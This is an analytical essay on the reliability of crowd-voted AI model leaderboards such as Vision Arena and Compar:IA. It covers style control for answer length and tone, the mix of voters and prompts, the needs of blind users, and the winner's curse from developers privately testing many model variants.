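Chou and colleagues checked how refusals affect the image-chat ranking by ranking the models again without the battles in which a model refused. The top eight stayed in the same order. Claude 3 Sonnet moved up one place, past InternVL2, and Claude 3 Haiku moved up one, past Reka Flash. Refusals may have lowered those two Claude models slightly, but they had little effect on the overall ranking. The effect could be larger elsewhere, because the site screened out many of the requests that models are most likely to refuse.

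### Remedies and their costs

Operators can't solve this problem by adjusting scores for length and formatting, because that doesn't help voters tell which answer is right. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tried such adjustments on 137,000 text votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They compared the rankings with outside benchmarks and found no sign that the adjusted ones measured capability better.

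Giving raters a reference answer, as Reka did for Vibe-Eval, addresses the problem directly but works only if the reference is correct. Padlewski and colleagues reviewed their reference answers in two rounds and still found errors when they later looked at the results. The method also requires prompts with one right answer, which has to be written in advance. An arena that accepted only such prompts would exclude the jokes, logos and one-word questions.

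Expert voters know more, but they are slow and expensive, and may not separate the models any better. Surge AI's specialists judge answers to questions from their own work, often knowing how things turned out, and can spend hours on one response. At that rate, nobody could collect the thousand votes a day that Vision Arena receives. When Padlewski and colleagues formed a committee of technical experts for their test, its members graded every model so harshly that most of the scores were nearly indistinguishable. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4V stayed clearly ahead. The harsh grades may well have been fair to the models of early 2024, but they are not much use for ranking the rest.

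A cheaper approach is to ask about accuracy separately from preference. *LPOI* (2025), a paper on training image-chat models to hallucinate less, used raters who had done well in earlier tests. They saw an image and two responses, and earned $0.25 for each question in which they chose the response with fewer hallucinations. Having three such raters review every Vision Arena battle would cost about $750 a day, or about $270,000 a year, which a company of Arena's size could afford. Homework and diagrams would cost more, because raters have to do more than look at the image. The *LPOI* raters also had to choose "tie" when both answers were wrong, so this method would show which model is more accurate but not whether either is accurate enough.

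In *REPA* (2025), a study of Russian text answers, annotators compared two answers on each type of error in turn, with options for both good and both bad. A single error was enough to count as a failure. Annotators then gave their overall impression separately, with no rules. This method shows where preference and accuracy differ, but many arena volunteers would leave if they had to fill in a questionnaire instead of clicking once. An arena could instead add one question, "Which answer is more accurate?", and include "I can't tell" as an option. The share of voters who choose that option on homework questions would be worth publishing.

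Model judges cost far less than human raters, but they make some of the same mistakes. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) reproduces a case in which two explanations both failed to reach the right answer, yet GPT-4o gave full marks for correctness to the one people had preferred. Judges do better with a reference answer to compare against, though someone has to write it. Using Vibe-Eval's references, Reka's model judge picked the same winner as human raters in 94% of comparisons on normal prompts and 97% on hard ones, excluding ties.

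An operator could also leave the voting as it is and measure its error rate. It would take a random sample of battles on tasks with a definite answer, such as homework and reading text, and have people establish the answer afterwards. It would then publish how often voters chose the correct response when the other was wrong. At 30 minutes each, checking a thousand battles would take 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work for one person.

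## The influence of length, formatting and tone

In many battles, neither answer contains a mistake. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a dog on a beach and asks for a description. One answer is a single sentence about a brown dog running with a red ball. The other is a paragraph that also mentions the wet sand, the low sun and two people in the distance. Both are correct, and the user votes for the longer one. The model that produced it may have detected more in the picture, or the user may simply like longer answers.

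A single vote swayed by length hardly matters, but some models write long answers every time, so their scores reflect both how well they answer and how much voters like long answers. Statisticians call this confounding. Length varies from model to model and also affects the vote, so its effect looks like part of the model's strength.

### How style control works

Style control is an attempt to separate the two by adding features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry model. LMSYS (2024) introduced it for the text ranking on 28 August 2024, and Chou and colleagues later applied it to image battles. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain the calculation. The first version counted the tokens, headers, bold passages and lists in each answer, then compared the two answers on each count:

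normalised difference = (count in A − count in B) / (count in A + count in B)

Dividing the difference in length by the total length makes the measure proportional. A gap of 20 tokens counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The features also need a common scale to compare their effects, usually the standard deviation, which measures how widely a feature varies across battles.

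The differences then go into the formula for the vote:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + length coefficient × length difference + the same for headers, bold and lists

The regression estimates the models' strengths and the coefficients together. The length coefficient works like a bonus for the longer answer, and the strengths reflect the preferences that remain after subtracting that bonus.

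For example, suppose that model B beats model A in 60% of battles, a lead of 70 points, and that B's answers are typically one standard deviation longer. If the length coefficient is 0.27, the extra length accounts for about 47 points of that lead (0.27 × 173.7). B's adjusted lead is therefore about 23 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 53% when both answers have the same length.

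The calculation depends on each model's answers varying in length. If B's answers were always longer than A's by the same amount, no formula could separate the effect of length on B's lead from the effect of strength. In practice, B's answers are sometimes shorter than usual and A's are sometimes longer. The regression estimates the length bonus largely from how the votes shift in those battles.

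### What the image votes showed

Chou and colleagues estimated these coefficients from the 2024 VisionArena battles. They also added a measure of how specific an answer is, using a program to count its named entities, such as people, places and organisations.

The table lists most of their results. The third column converts the length coefficient into the chance that the longer of two answers wins when the models are equally strong and the lengths differ by one standard deviation. This conversion assumes that the coefficients are expressed per standard deviation.

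| Prompts | Length | Chance that the longer answer wins | Bold text | Lists | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | 0.46 | 61% | 0.07 | −0.04 | 0.09 |
| Creative writing | 0.36 | 59% | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| Humour | 0.30 | 57% | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| All prompts | 0.27 | 57% | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.13 |
| Reading text in the image | 0.25 | 56% | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.14 |
| Diagrams | 0.20 | 55% | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.15 |
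| Coding | 0.20 | 55% | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0.12 |
| Homework | 0.19 | 55% | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.08 |
| Identifying things | 0.17 | 54% | 0.16 | −0.07 | 0.25 |

Length had the largest effect overall, about twice that of named entities and five times that of bold text. Headers, which the table leaves out, had coefficients between 0 and −0.04. With 30,000 battles, an overall coefficient has a margin of error of roughly 0.02, so the overall effects of lists and headers are barely distinguishable from zero. The margins are wider for single tasks, but the difference between captioning and homework is far too large to be due to chance.

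Identification was the only task where length didn't have the largest effect. Someone who photographs a building and asks what it is wants a name, and voters favoured answers with more names. They also favoured bold text more than on any other task, perhaps because it makes the name easy to find. The program counts wrong names the same as right ones, so the coefficient for names measures a preference for specific answers, not necessarily accurate ones.

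When Chou and colleagues controlled for length and markdown, InternVL2, Reka Flash and LLaVA 1.6 fell in the rankings for most types of prompt, while Claude 3 Haiku and MiniCPM rose in most of them. The changes for InternVL2 and Haiku fit well with voters favoring longer answers, because InternVL2 gave the longest answers of the 16 models tested on the shared set of 500 prompts and Haiku gave the shortest. Before the adjustment, InternVL2 ranked 7th on captions and 9th overall, while Haiku ranked 15th on captions and 12th overall.

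The models' order changed most for captioning, humour and Vietnamese. The Vietnamese result deserves little weight because several models had fewer than 100 Vietnamese votes. In captioning, voters seldom rejected both answers, and many were choosing between two acceptable descriptions. Chou and colleagues suspect that these voters chose by style.

Long answers were not enough to put a weak model at the top. GPT-4o's answers to the 500 prompts were about 40% shorter than InternVL2's, but GPT-4o ranked second in the public votes, seven places above InternVL2.

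Style control had similar effects on the text leaderboard in 2024. Li and colleagues report that the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place.

### What Arena adjusts for now

Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The style-controlled ranking is very probably the default for Vision Arena. In August 2025, Arena made the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, without style control, the default for its search leaderboard, explaining that style has different effects in search than in ordinary chat. This exception suggests that the chat leaderboards used style control by default. As of 26 October 2026, the changelog lists no later change to the default for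 vision.

Arena doesn't appear to adjust for tone or emoji. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* announced that "sentiment control" would soon come to every category of the leaderboard. However, the data described in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers text battles up to July 2025, included only token and markdown counts for style control. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the changelog records every methodology update since July 2025, and it has no entry for sentiment or emoji. Any votes a model wins by being cheerful therefore probably still count toward its score.

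The coefficients in the table reflect the voters and models of 2024, and current coefficients may be different. LMArena found that the effects of style on votes were fairly stable in its 2025 data, which is mildly reassuring, but those data cover only about three months of text battles.

### When length is part of the quality

The argument for adjusted rankings is that voters favour long answers for reasons unrelated to quality. If the regression measures this preference correctly, removing it should leave a better measure of the models. But longer answers are often more useful. A student may learn more from a solution that shows each step, and someone who can't see the beach photograph would want to know about the two people in the distance.

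Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They give the example of a model that writes out its reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more likely to be correct. Style control would attribute some of the votes for the better reasoning to length instead of to the model.

This matters most for captioning. Length has its largest coefficient there, but captions are mainly meant to describe what is in the picture, and a fuller description usually takes more words. Adding named entities to the regression doesn't solve this, because details such as "wet sand" and "a red ball" are not names. The large changes in the captioning ranking may therefore show that voters reward padding, detail, or both.

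The strongest argument on the other side is that a developer who knows long answers win votes can train a model to write more without making it any better at reading images. Chou and colleagues suspect that some developers did this, since InternVL2 and Reka Flash wrote unusually long answers for models of their class. They call it "preference hacking" but add that it isn't necessarily bad. Useless padding would raise a model's unadjusted score but have much less effect on its adjusted one.

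The unadjusted score estimates how often people prefer a model's answers as written, while the adjusted score estimates how often they would prefer them if both models wrote equally long answers with similar formatting. The unadjusted score is arguably more relevant to someone choosing an assistant for everyday use, since they will receive the answers as written. A company that plans to limit every answer to two sentences might learn more from the adjusted score, although that score doesn't measure how well either model follows such a limit.

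A single length coefficient also fits some tasks badly. The overall coefficient of 0.27 takes 47 points from a model whose answers are longer by one standard deviation, but the same extra length was worth about 80 points on captions and about 33 on homework. The overall ranking therefore corrects too little for length on captions and too much on homework. Rankings for individual tasks can avoid this by using separate coefficients.

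The formula also gives the same bonus for every doubling of length. Going from 20 tokens to 40 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, although the first increase may add a missing fact and the second may only tire the reader. The longer answer gets a bonus even when a user asks for a one-line caption and would presumably prefer the shorter one.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared adjusted rankings of text models with outside benchmarks and found no sign that the adjustment had brought the rankings closer to ability. This is a reason not to call adjusted scores a measure of pure ability, but the adjustment may still be useful because a ranking of user preferences need not match a benchmark.

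### What a coefficient can't show

The length coefficient of 0.46 for captions comes from answers that models happened to write, so it doesn't show that a developer could make a model win 61% of its battles against an equal by padding its captions. A model may write more because it knows more. If it recognises the beach in a photograph, it can say where the photograph was taken and what the place is known for. The longer answer then wins partly because of that knowledge, and the coefficient overstates the effect of length itself. A model that doesn't recognise the beach may instead fill space with vague remarks, which would make the coefficient understate the effect.

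An experiment that changes the length of an answer while keeping its content would test the effect of length directly. Li and colleagues wrote that they looked forward to running randomised trials of length and markdown. An arena could, for example, have a second model shorten a random half of all captions without removing any facts, then compare how often the short and long versions win. Formatting would be even easier to test, because removing bold type or turning a list into sentences barely changes the content. Rewriting would delay the answers slightly, and people would have to check a sample of the rewrites for lost facts.

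### Tone and emoji

Counts of tokens and lists also don't measure how friendly or confident an answer sounds. LMArena studied tone in text battles by having Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sort answers into five classes from "very negative" to "very positive". Against neutral answers, very positive answers won 64% of their battles, positive answers won 59%, and negative answers won 36%.

These raw rates partly reflect which models write cheerfully, since a strong model with a cheerful manner wins many battles for other reasons. The regression takes the models' strengths into account and gives tone a small role:

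| Feature | Coefficient with length and markdown included | Coefficient without them |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Very positive tone | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive tone | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral tone | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative tone | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Number of emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |

The coefficient for a very positive tone fell by about a third when the regression included length and formatting, so some of the tone's apparent advantage seems to come from longer or more heavily formatted answers. Emoji made almost no difference once tone was in the regression. Adding tone and emoji to style control still changed the ranking, lowering Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and raising Claude 3.7, which has a more neutral tone.

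Oddly, very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65% of the time. The samples in LMArena's post suggest a possible reason, which is that an answer's tone can get mixed up with its correctness. In the "very negative" sample, the model bluntly but correctly tells a user that nobody ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. In the "negative" sample, the model scolds a user over the wording of a riddle and then says that Sally has seven sisters, when the answer is one. Two samples prove little, however. Very negative answers may also have been so rare that their win rates are unreliable.

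An experiment can separate tone from content more cleanly. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and selected replies that said they were. Language models then rewrote each reply to be more receptive, meaning more willing to engage with the poster's view, while keeping the verdict. The rewrites changed the average length by fewer than seven words. Two hundred people each judged five pairs, with the original and the rewrite side by side in random order.

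Rewriting raised the average rating of replies written by people by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale, but that of replies written by language models by only 0.13 points (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.24). The smaller figure is more relevant to a leaderboard, where models are compared only with other models. The researchers measured a large increase in receptiveness for both kinds of reply, so weak rewriting doesn't explain the smaller gain. Chat models tend to be polite already, whereas some of the Reddit comments were harsh or offered little beyond a verdict.

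This suggests that extra tact wins a modern chat model few votes, but the evidence is indirect. The participants rated moral advice, not answers about images, and even a small difference in ratings could decide a close vote. The experiment also did not test flattery, because Isley and colleagues deliberately kept verdicts the same, and a model that flatters changes its verdict, for example by calling a mediocre drawing wonderful.

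### The same words, shown differently

The way a site displays an answer can affect votes even when the text is identical. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied this on the French arena Compar:IA. From March 2026, when someone opened with a prompt that a model had already answered, the site chose at random whether to generate a new answer, displayed as the model wrote it, or show the stored answer all at once.

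The researchers found 265 texts that had been shown to voters both gradually and all at once. On average, the same text won 57% of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. If the opposing answers were similar in both cases, this is a difference of about 200 points on the leaderboard scale, far more than the 47 points for one standard deviation of length. Voters also called the text superficial or incorrect more often when it appeared all at once.

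Most people are used to watching a chatbot write. Readers may mistake a finished block of text for a stock reply, especially next to an answer that is still appearing, or they may skim it. Chen and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. A longer wait doesn't seem to make readers favor an answer more. Among answers that appeared gradually, the estimates rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait.

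Adjusting for length and markdown can't remove this effect, since both versions of a text have the same length and markdown. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also controls for loading time, which might capture part of it. Stored answers are probably less common in image chat, where most users bring their own pictures. An arena that reuses answers could avoid the problem by showing them at the speed of fresh ones.

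## Whose questions and whose preferences are counted

Style control changes how analysts interpret the votes, but not who voted or which images they uploaded. A score is an average over those voters and images, while a reader choosing an assistant cares about other people and other images. For example, a hospital that wants a model to read handwritten referral letters needs to know which one its clerks would prefer on those letters. Students' votes on memes help only if the clerks would rank the models in the same order.

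The prompts or voters behind a leaderboard may not represent the tasks or people its reader cares about. An analyst can correct for unrepresentative prompts by ranking the models again on only the relevant ones, if there are enough of them. Correcting for unrepresentative voters requires knowing who they are, and public arenas rarely collect that information.

### Who uses Vision Arena, and for what

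Chou and colleagues inferred from the languages and topics of the conversations in 2024 that most users probably lived in North America, Europe or East Asia and worked in technical fields. The inference about their work is shaky, because a physics problem can come from an engineer or from a high school student doing homework.

The prompts are better evidence. Most required the model to read text in the image, and many were homework problems or questions about diagrams. People also asked models to identify paintings and places, explain jokes and write stories. Chou and colleagues name three important uses that the data barely cover: medicine, geospatial work (such as interpreting satellite images) and help for people who cannot see well. A high rank is therefore weak evidence that a model is good at any of these.

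WildVision's users asked different questions. When Lu and colleagues had GPT-4V sort the voted conversations by subject, the most common was entertainment, mainly games, films and television. Chou and colleagues grouped English conversations from WildVision and VisionArena by topic. WildVision's groups included "Rice Leaf Disease Identification" and detailed descriptions of a cartoon dog, and many of the prompts in groups like these were duplicates. VisionArena's groups were broader and included coding, web design and handwriting, which were missing from WildVision's groups. Images also repeated less often on VisionArena, where 76% of battles had unique images, compared with 56% on WildVision.

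The subject of the image affected the scores. On WildVision's entertainment images, GPT-4o led GPT-4V by 185 points, which means winning about 74% of their battles. On images of objects, it led by 94 points, which means winning about 63%. Reka Flash was 108 points behind GPT-4V on entertainment images but 13 points ahead on images that called for expert knowledge. These figures are rough because GPT-4o and Reka Flash had both been in few battles.

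Both teams also built an automatic test from 500 of their own site's prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. WildVision's test had a rank correlation of 0.94 with WildVision's human votes but only 0.80 with Vision Arena's. The test built from VisionArena prompts reached 0.97 with Vision Arena's votes. The prompts are a likely reason each test matched its own site's ranking so well, although the two tests gave GPT-4o different instructions and the comparisons covered different models.

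### Battles and ordinary chats

Even on one site, people ask different things when comparing models than when using one. Chatbot Arena also let visitors talk to a single model of their choice, which the operators call direct chat. Chou and colleagues found more coding, homework and diagram questions in direct chats, and more captioning, humour and creative writing in battles. Prompts averaged 90 tokens in the released battles and 184 in the released direct chats.

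Chou and colleagues suspect that people used direct chat to get free help from commercial models with their daily tasks. Battles may instead encourage people to give the models small tests. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes this risk on the French government's text arena, where users may send short, simplified prompts instead of doing real work.

The difference matters most in the middle of the ranking. InternVL2 ranked four places higher on captions than on homework, so it gained from voters who often asked for captions. But the same six models took the top six places on both tasks. Arena's newer practice of turning some single-model chats into battles should bring the mix closer to ordinary use among Arena's visitors.

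An analyst can also weight prompts to match how people use assistants elsewhere. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) used text votes from LMArena to estimate how voters' preferences varied with the prompt, then averaged those preferences over a mix of prompts similar to ChatGPT's. Voters favoured models with high scores on knowledge tests whatever the prompt. High scores on coding tests were associated with more favourable votes on maths and coding prompts, but less favourable votes on writing, casual conversation and requests for information. An arena with many programmers among its voters could therefore overrate models with high coding scores for other users.

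Giving some types of prompt more weight cannot make up for prompts that nobody sent. If an arena has almost no medical images, weighting them more heavily mostly amplifies the random noise in a few votes. It also doesn't change who voted, and a programmer may judge a poem differently from a poet.

### What the filters take out

Filters also change the mix of questions. Vision Arena moderated battles more strictly than direct chats, where the operators ran the text filter only for commercial models. The filters may therefore account for part of the difference between battles and direct chats, although they can hardly explain the extra homework questions.

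Before releasing the data, Chou and colleagues used Google's image-analysis software to remove human faces and personal details. Votes on a family photograph or a payslip could have counted on the live leaderboard, but outside researchers cannot study them. Someone who wants an assistant to describe family photographs would therefore learn little from analyzing the released captions.

Compar:IA's operators exclude about 5% of conversations and their votes from publication because software detects personal data in the conversations. This removes some topics more than others, since people are more likely to reveal who they are when they ask about their own illness or employer than when they ask about impersonal subjects. Termignon and colleagues think users also withhold confidential and work-related prompts because the site may publish them. Vision Arena's visitors also had to accept publication,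 so they probably withheld medical scans and contracts for the same reason.

### What an overall rank conceals

The table shows how the ranks of some models in the VisionArena data depended on the language and the task. An asterisk marks a rank based on fewer than 100 votes.

| Model | Overall | English | Chinese | Russian | Captioning | Identifying things |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
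| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| InternVL2 26B | 9 | 8 | 4 | 14 | 7 | 12* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12 | 16 | 11 | 11 | 15 | 13 |
| Reka Core | 13 | 13 | 14 | 12 | 14 | 9 |
| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 14 | 11 | 15 | 16 | 13 | 16 |
| MiniCPM v2.6 | 15 | 12 | 12* | 15* | 16 | 14* |

InternVL2 ranked 4th in Chinese but 14th in Russian, so a Chinese speaker who relied on the overall ranking would have underrated it and a Russian speaker would have overrated it. Claude 3 Haiku ranked 12th overall but 16th of 17 in English, so the overall ranking was misleading even for speakers of the site's main interface language.

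Some of these jumps are probably due to chance. After a hundred battles between equal models, a score has a margin of error of about 68 points, so even a rank without an asterisk can be several places off. Chou and colleagues ranked 17 models in 14 categories and languages, and the most striking results in a table that size will include some flukes. InternVL2's ten-place difference between Chinese and Russian is probably too large to be a fluke, but Reka Core's rise from 13th to 9th at identifying things could easily be one.

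A pattern across related models is more convincing than a change in one model's rank. The three Gemini models in the data ranked 1st, 4th and 7th overall but 3rd, 7th and 9th in Chinese. Chou and colleagues found that the Gemini models generally did worse outside English.

The task labels also add some error, because a small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, assigned them. It found only 64% of the humour prompts that a larger Gemini model identified, but 97% of the homework prompts.

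### Two groups with opposite tastes

People who ask the same question in the same language can still want different answers. Suppose students and professionals both upload maths problems. Model A explains every step, and model B gives only the result with a short check. Students prefer A in 70% of battles, and professionals prefer B in 70%, so each group's favourite leads by 147 points within that group.

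| Students' share of the votes | Battles A wins | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 46% | −28 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 54% | +28 |

If each group casts the same number of votes, A and B tie on the leaderboard, although hardly anyone is indifferent between them. If students' share of the votes rises from 40% to 60%, A overtakes B even though no one has changed their mind.

A group's share of the votes can also differ from its share of users. If students are 40% of users but each votes twice as often as a professional, they cast 57% of the votes. A then leads by 20 points, although most users belong to the group that prefers B.

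An operator who knows which group each voter belongs to can weight the votes to match a chosen population. A hospital, a school and a national government would each choose different weights. Publishing a separate ranking for each group avoids that choice, but leaves fewer votes for each ranking. Splitting the votes evenly among 22 groups makes each margin of error nearly five times as wide.

Compar:IA's operators cannot do either, as Termignon and colleagues acknowledge, because they collect no information on age, job or education. Compar:IA still gives some idea of how much a ranking changes with a different public. Zilinskas and colleagues compared its ranking with LMArena's text ranking for 49 models on both sites and found a rank correlation of 0.79, so the two publics agree on much of the order, with many exceptions. Language alone does not seem to explain the differences, since the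 correlation with LMArena's French-only ranking was 0.78, over 40 models.

### Recruiting a balanced group of voters

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited voters for *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* rather than relying on volunteers. They work for Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants, so they have a commercial reason to criticize volunteer arenas. Their study, HUMAINE, had 23,404 participants from 22 groups in the United States and Britain, defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic, sent at least three messages to two anonymous text models, and then judged them.

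The researchers estimated a baseline strength for every chat model, plus an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. A young Democrat's vote, for example, counted as evidence about both young people and Democrats, and the researchers used a statistical model to determine which of the two explained a preference. For the overall ranking, they weighted the adjustments by each group's share of the census population.

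Voters' preferences differed most by age. Among 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked 1st among Americans aged 18 to 34 and 2nd among Britons of that age, but 5th among Americans and 10th among Britons aged 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older voters and came first overall.

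Chance must account for some of this. Each of the 22 groups supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 appearances per model, and a small change in score can move a model several places where scores are close. But chance should affect political and ethnic groups at least as much, so it does not explain why age stands out.

HUMAINE's participants also asked different questions. Health was their most common subject, at 12.9% of conversations, while technical assistance accounted for 2.4%. On Compar:IA, which many schools and universities use, health accounts for 3.2% of prompts and science and technology for 17.7%. The two studies categorized topics differently, but that is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap on health. Changing the voters therefore also changes the prompts, and we cannot tell from HUMAINE how much of the disagreement between age groups comes from taste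 and how much from what each group asked.

HUMAINE covers only text and two countries. Its results suggest that a ranking of image assistants would also vary with age, but not by how much. For example, older users may care more about large, readable transcriptions of small print, which a text-only study would miss.

Scale AI likewise criticises popular leaderboards for relying on hobbyists, and its competing text leaderboard, Showdown, offers rankings by country, age, education and language. Showdown's voters are unpaid members of the company's pool of contributors, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). They are far from a cross-section of the public. Scale AI's own report shows that 89% of users have a college degree, 58% are between 18 and 34, and only 7% are 55 or older. If age matters as much as HUMAINE suggests, Showdown's overall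 ranking mostly reflects young people's preferences. Because Scale AI publishes these figures, readers can see the imbalance and use the ranking for a particular age group instead.

### Descriptions for people who cannot see the picture

Blind users of image chat have needs that differ sharply from those of the typical voter, a sighted person who can already see the picture when asking for a caption in a battle. Blind users ask because they cannot see it, and they may act on the answer, for example by stepping off a kerb.

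Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, asked six blind and low-vision people to judge models' descriptions of street scenes. The participants strongly preferred a short overview followed by details. They wanted directions and distances in metres or steps, and disliked vague warnings to watch out for cars. In a second round, they again preferred this format but still disagreed about how much detail to include. Six people are too few to rank models, but enough to show that a sighted arena voter might choose the wrong description for them, since that voter would gain little from reading that a parked car is four steps ahead on the right.

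Kim and colleagues then used 25 sighted annotators for the large-scale part of the work, because recruiting enough blind participants was impractical. Sighted people cannot judge whether a description would make a blind pedestrian feel safe, so the researchers had them check things like whether the directions and distances were accurate. This is a sensible use of sighted raters, but their scores are based on what the researchers learned from six people.

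*Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models with Blind and Low Vision People Visual* (2025) used questions that blind and low-vision people had asked about images, but the researchers decided among themselves which descriptions answered them better. Blind and low-vision people should have made those judgments.

Blind users might also vote for inaccurate descriptions that sound certain. *CANVAS* (2026), a paper on describing art, cites earlier research in which blind people put too much trust in confident captions. Blind voters could tell an organiser which descriptions are useful, but sighted people would still have to check the descriptions against the image.

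### Questions that no fixed test supplies

The best argument for the volunteer arena is that its users keep asking questions no evaluator would have written. Chou and colleagues checked 200,000 VisionArena conversations for questions that nearly matched ones in four standard tests, and found 70. The images are often as unexpected as the questions, and the people who upload them usually know why they want an answer. HUMAINE's participants also chose their own topics, but they took part to earn £9 an hour and had to think of something to ask.

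LMArena argues that its changing prompts and rotating users reduce bias and reflect diverse real-world use. The prompts certainly change, but rotating users does less to diversify the voters, since new visitors who heard about the site from earlier ones may have similar jobs and tastes.

Recruiting paid participants also costs a lot more. A HUMAINE session took about 15 minutes, so each participant earned about £2.25. Paying for a thousand such sessions a day, roughly the rate at which Vision Arena collects votes, would cost more than £800,000 a year before recruitment fees.

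Operators could get some of the benefit for much less by inviting volunteers to give their age group, country and line of work. Termignon and colleagues are considering such optional questions for Compar:IA. Some people would skip them or lie, but even partial answers would show whether the ranking differs between, say, students and nurses. An operator could also have a balanced panel rejudge a sample of volunteers' battles, although the panel's members would never have needed to ask those questions.

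## Private testing and selective publication

A developer can enter several versions of an unreleased model in battles under code names, then release only the version that did best. Each version tested this way is a *private variant*. Readers of the leaderboard don't see the scores of the other versions. The published score will be too high on average, even if every vote is sincere and the voters and images are representative.

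### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model whose true strength is 1200 points. The copies meet different voters and opponents, so one may score 1190 and another 1212. Any single score is as likely to be too low as too high. The highest of the 27 scores is almost certainly above 1200 through luck, so publishing only that score would overstate the model's strength.

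The excess depends on the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score. A 95% margin extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, so a margin of 21 points means a standard error of about 11. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of 27 scores is on average 2.0 standard errors above the true strength, or about 21 points. With 3,000 votes per copy, the standard error is about 6 points and the excess is about 13.

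| Identical copies tested | Average excess of the best score, margin of ±21 | Average excess, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 16 | 10 |
| 27 | 21 | 13 |
| 50 | 24 | 14 |

The first few copies contribute most of the excess. Going from 27 to 50 copies adds only one to three points, while collecting four times as many votes halves the excess.

A 13-point gain would move a typical model in Arena's top 20 up about four places. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the top model beat the 20th in 58% of battles. That win rate corresponds to a gap of 56 points, or about three points per place.

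Economists call this effect the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. It can occur without private testing. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured it on 14 benchmarks, most of them tests of coding, customer service or following instructions. They used half of each benchmark's tasks to rank the models and the other half to score them again. The leader's score in the first half was off by 2.38 percentage points on average. A statistical correction that estimates luck by repeatedly re-ranking the models on random samples of tasks reduced the error to 0.73 points.

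On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Xu and colleagues estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to the leaders' score of 79.2%. Seven of the record's 13 increases in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. The top model in any close ranking is therefore probably a little overrated, and a developer who picks the best of its own variants adds a second round of selection.

Testing many private variants gives a developer more independent chances at a high score in an arena than on a fixed test. Models from the same developer tend to fail the same test questions, so their test scores rise and fall together, whereas each variant in an arena is scored on its own battles. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, fitted scores to 135,632 public Arena battles and found almost no correlation between the chance errors of models from the same developer.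 They analyzed only five pairs of models and caution that the result partly reflects how the scores are calculated.

They also calculated how large a lead must be to remain statistically significant when a developer tests several variants privately and publishes only the best. A model normally has to lead a given rival by about 1.6 standard errors of the gap to pass a one-sided 5% test. If it was the best of 27 variants with independent errors, it has to lead by about 2.7. With 3,000 votes per model, that raises the required lead from about 15 points to about 24. In the Arena data, the first-place model led by 2.5 standard errors, which passes the ordinary test but fails the stricter one. A lead of 3.9 standard errors lower in the table passes both.

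### Forty-three private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* brought the practice to wide attention in 2025. The study scraped about 5,800 battles from Chatbot Arena between January and March of that year and recorded what the anonymous models said about their identity. It counted 27 private variants from Meta in March alone, shortly before the company released Llama 4, and ten from Google over the three months. It found one from Reka, a small developer, and none from academic labs.

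These counts cover only the main board. The team found another 16 Meta variants on the vision board, for a total of 43. A model can name the wrong developer, particularly if it was trained on another model's answers, but the site's operators did not dispute the count when they replied to the paper.

Privately testing 16 variants on the vision board could inflate a developer's best score about as much as testing 27 on the main board, because new image models usually have fewer votes and so less precise scores. If a developer tested 16 equally good variants until each had a margin of error of 16 points, as a new ByteDance model had in February 2026, the best score would be about 14 points too high on average. The gap between first and fourth place in March was also about 14 points.

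That gain is hypothetical. The researchers could not see the private variants' scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained on either board or whether it chose its model by arena score alone.

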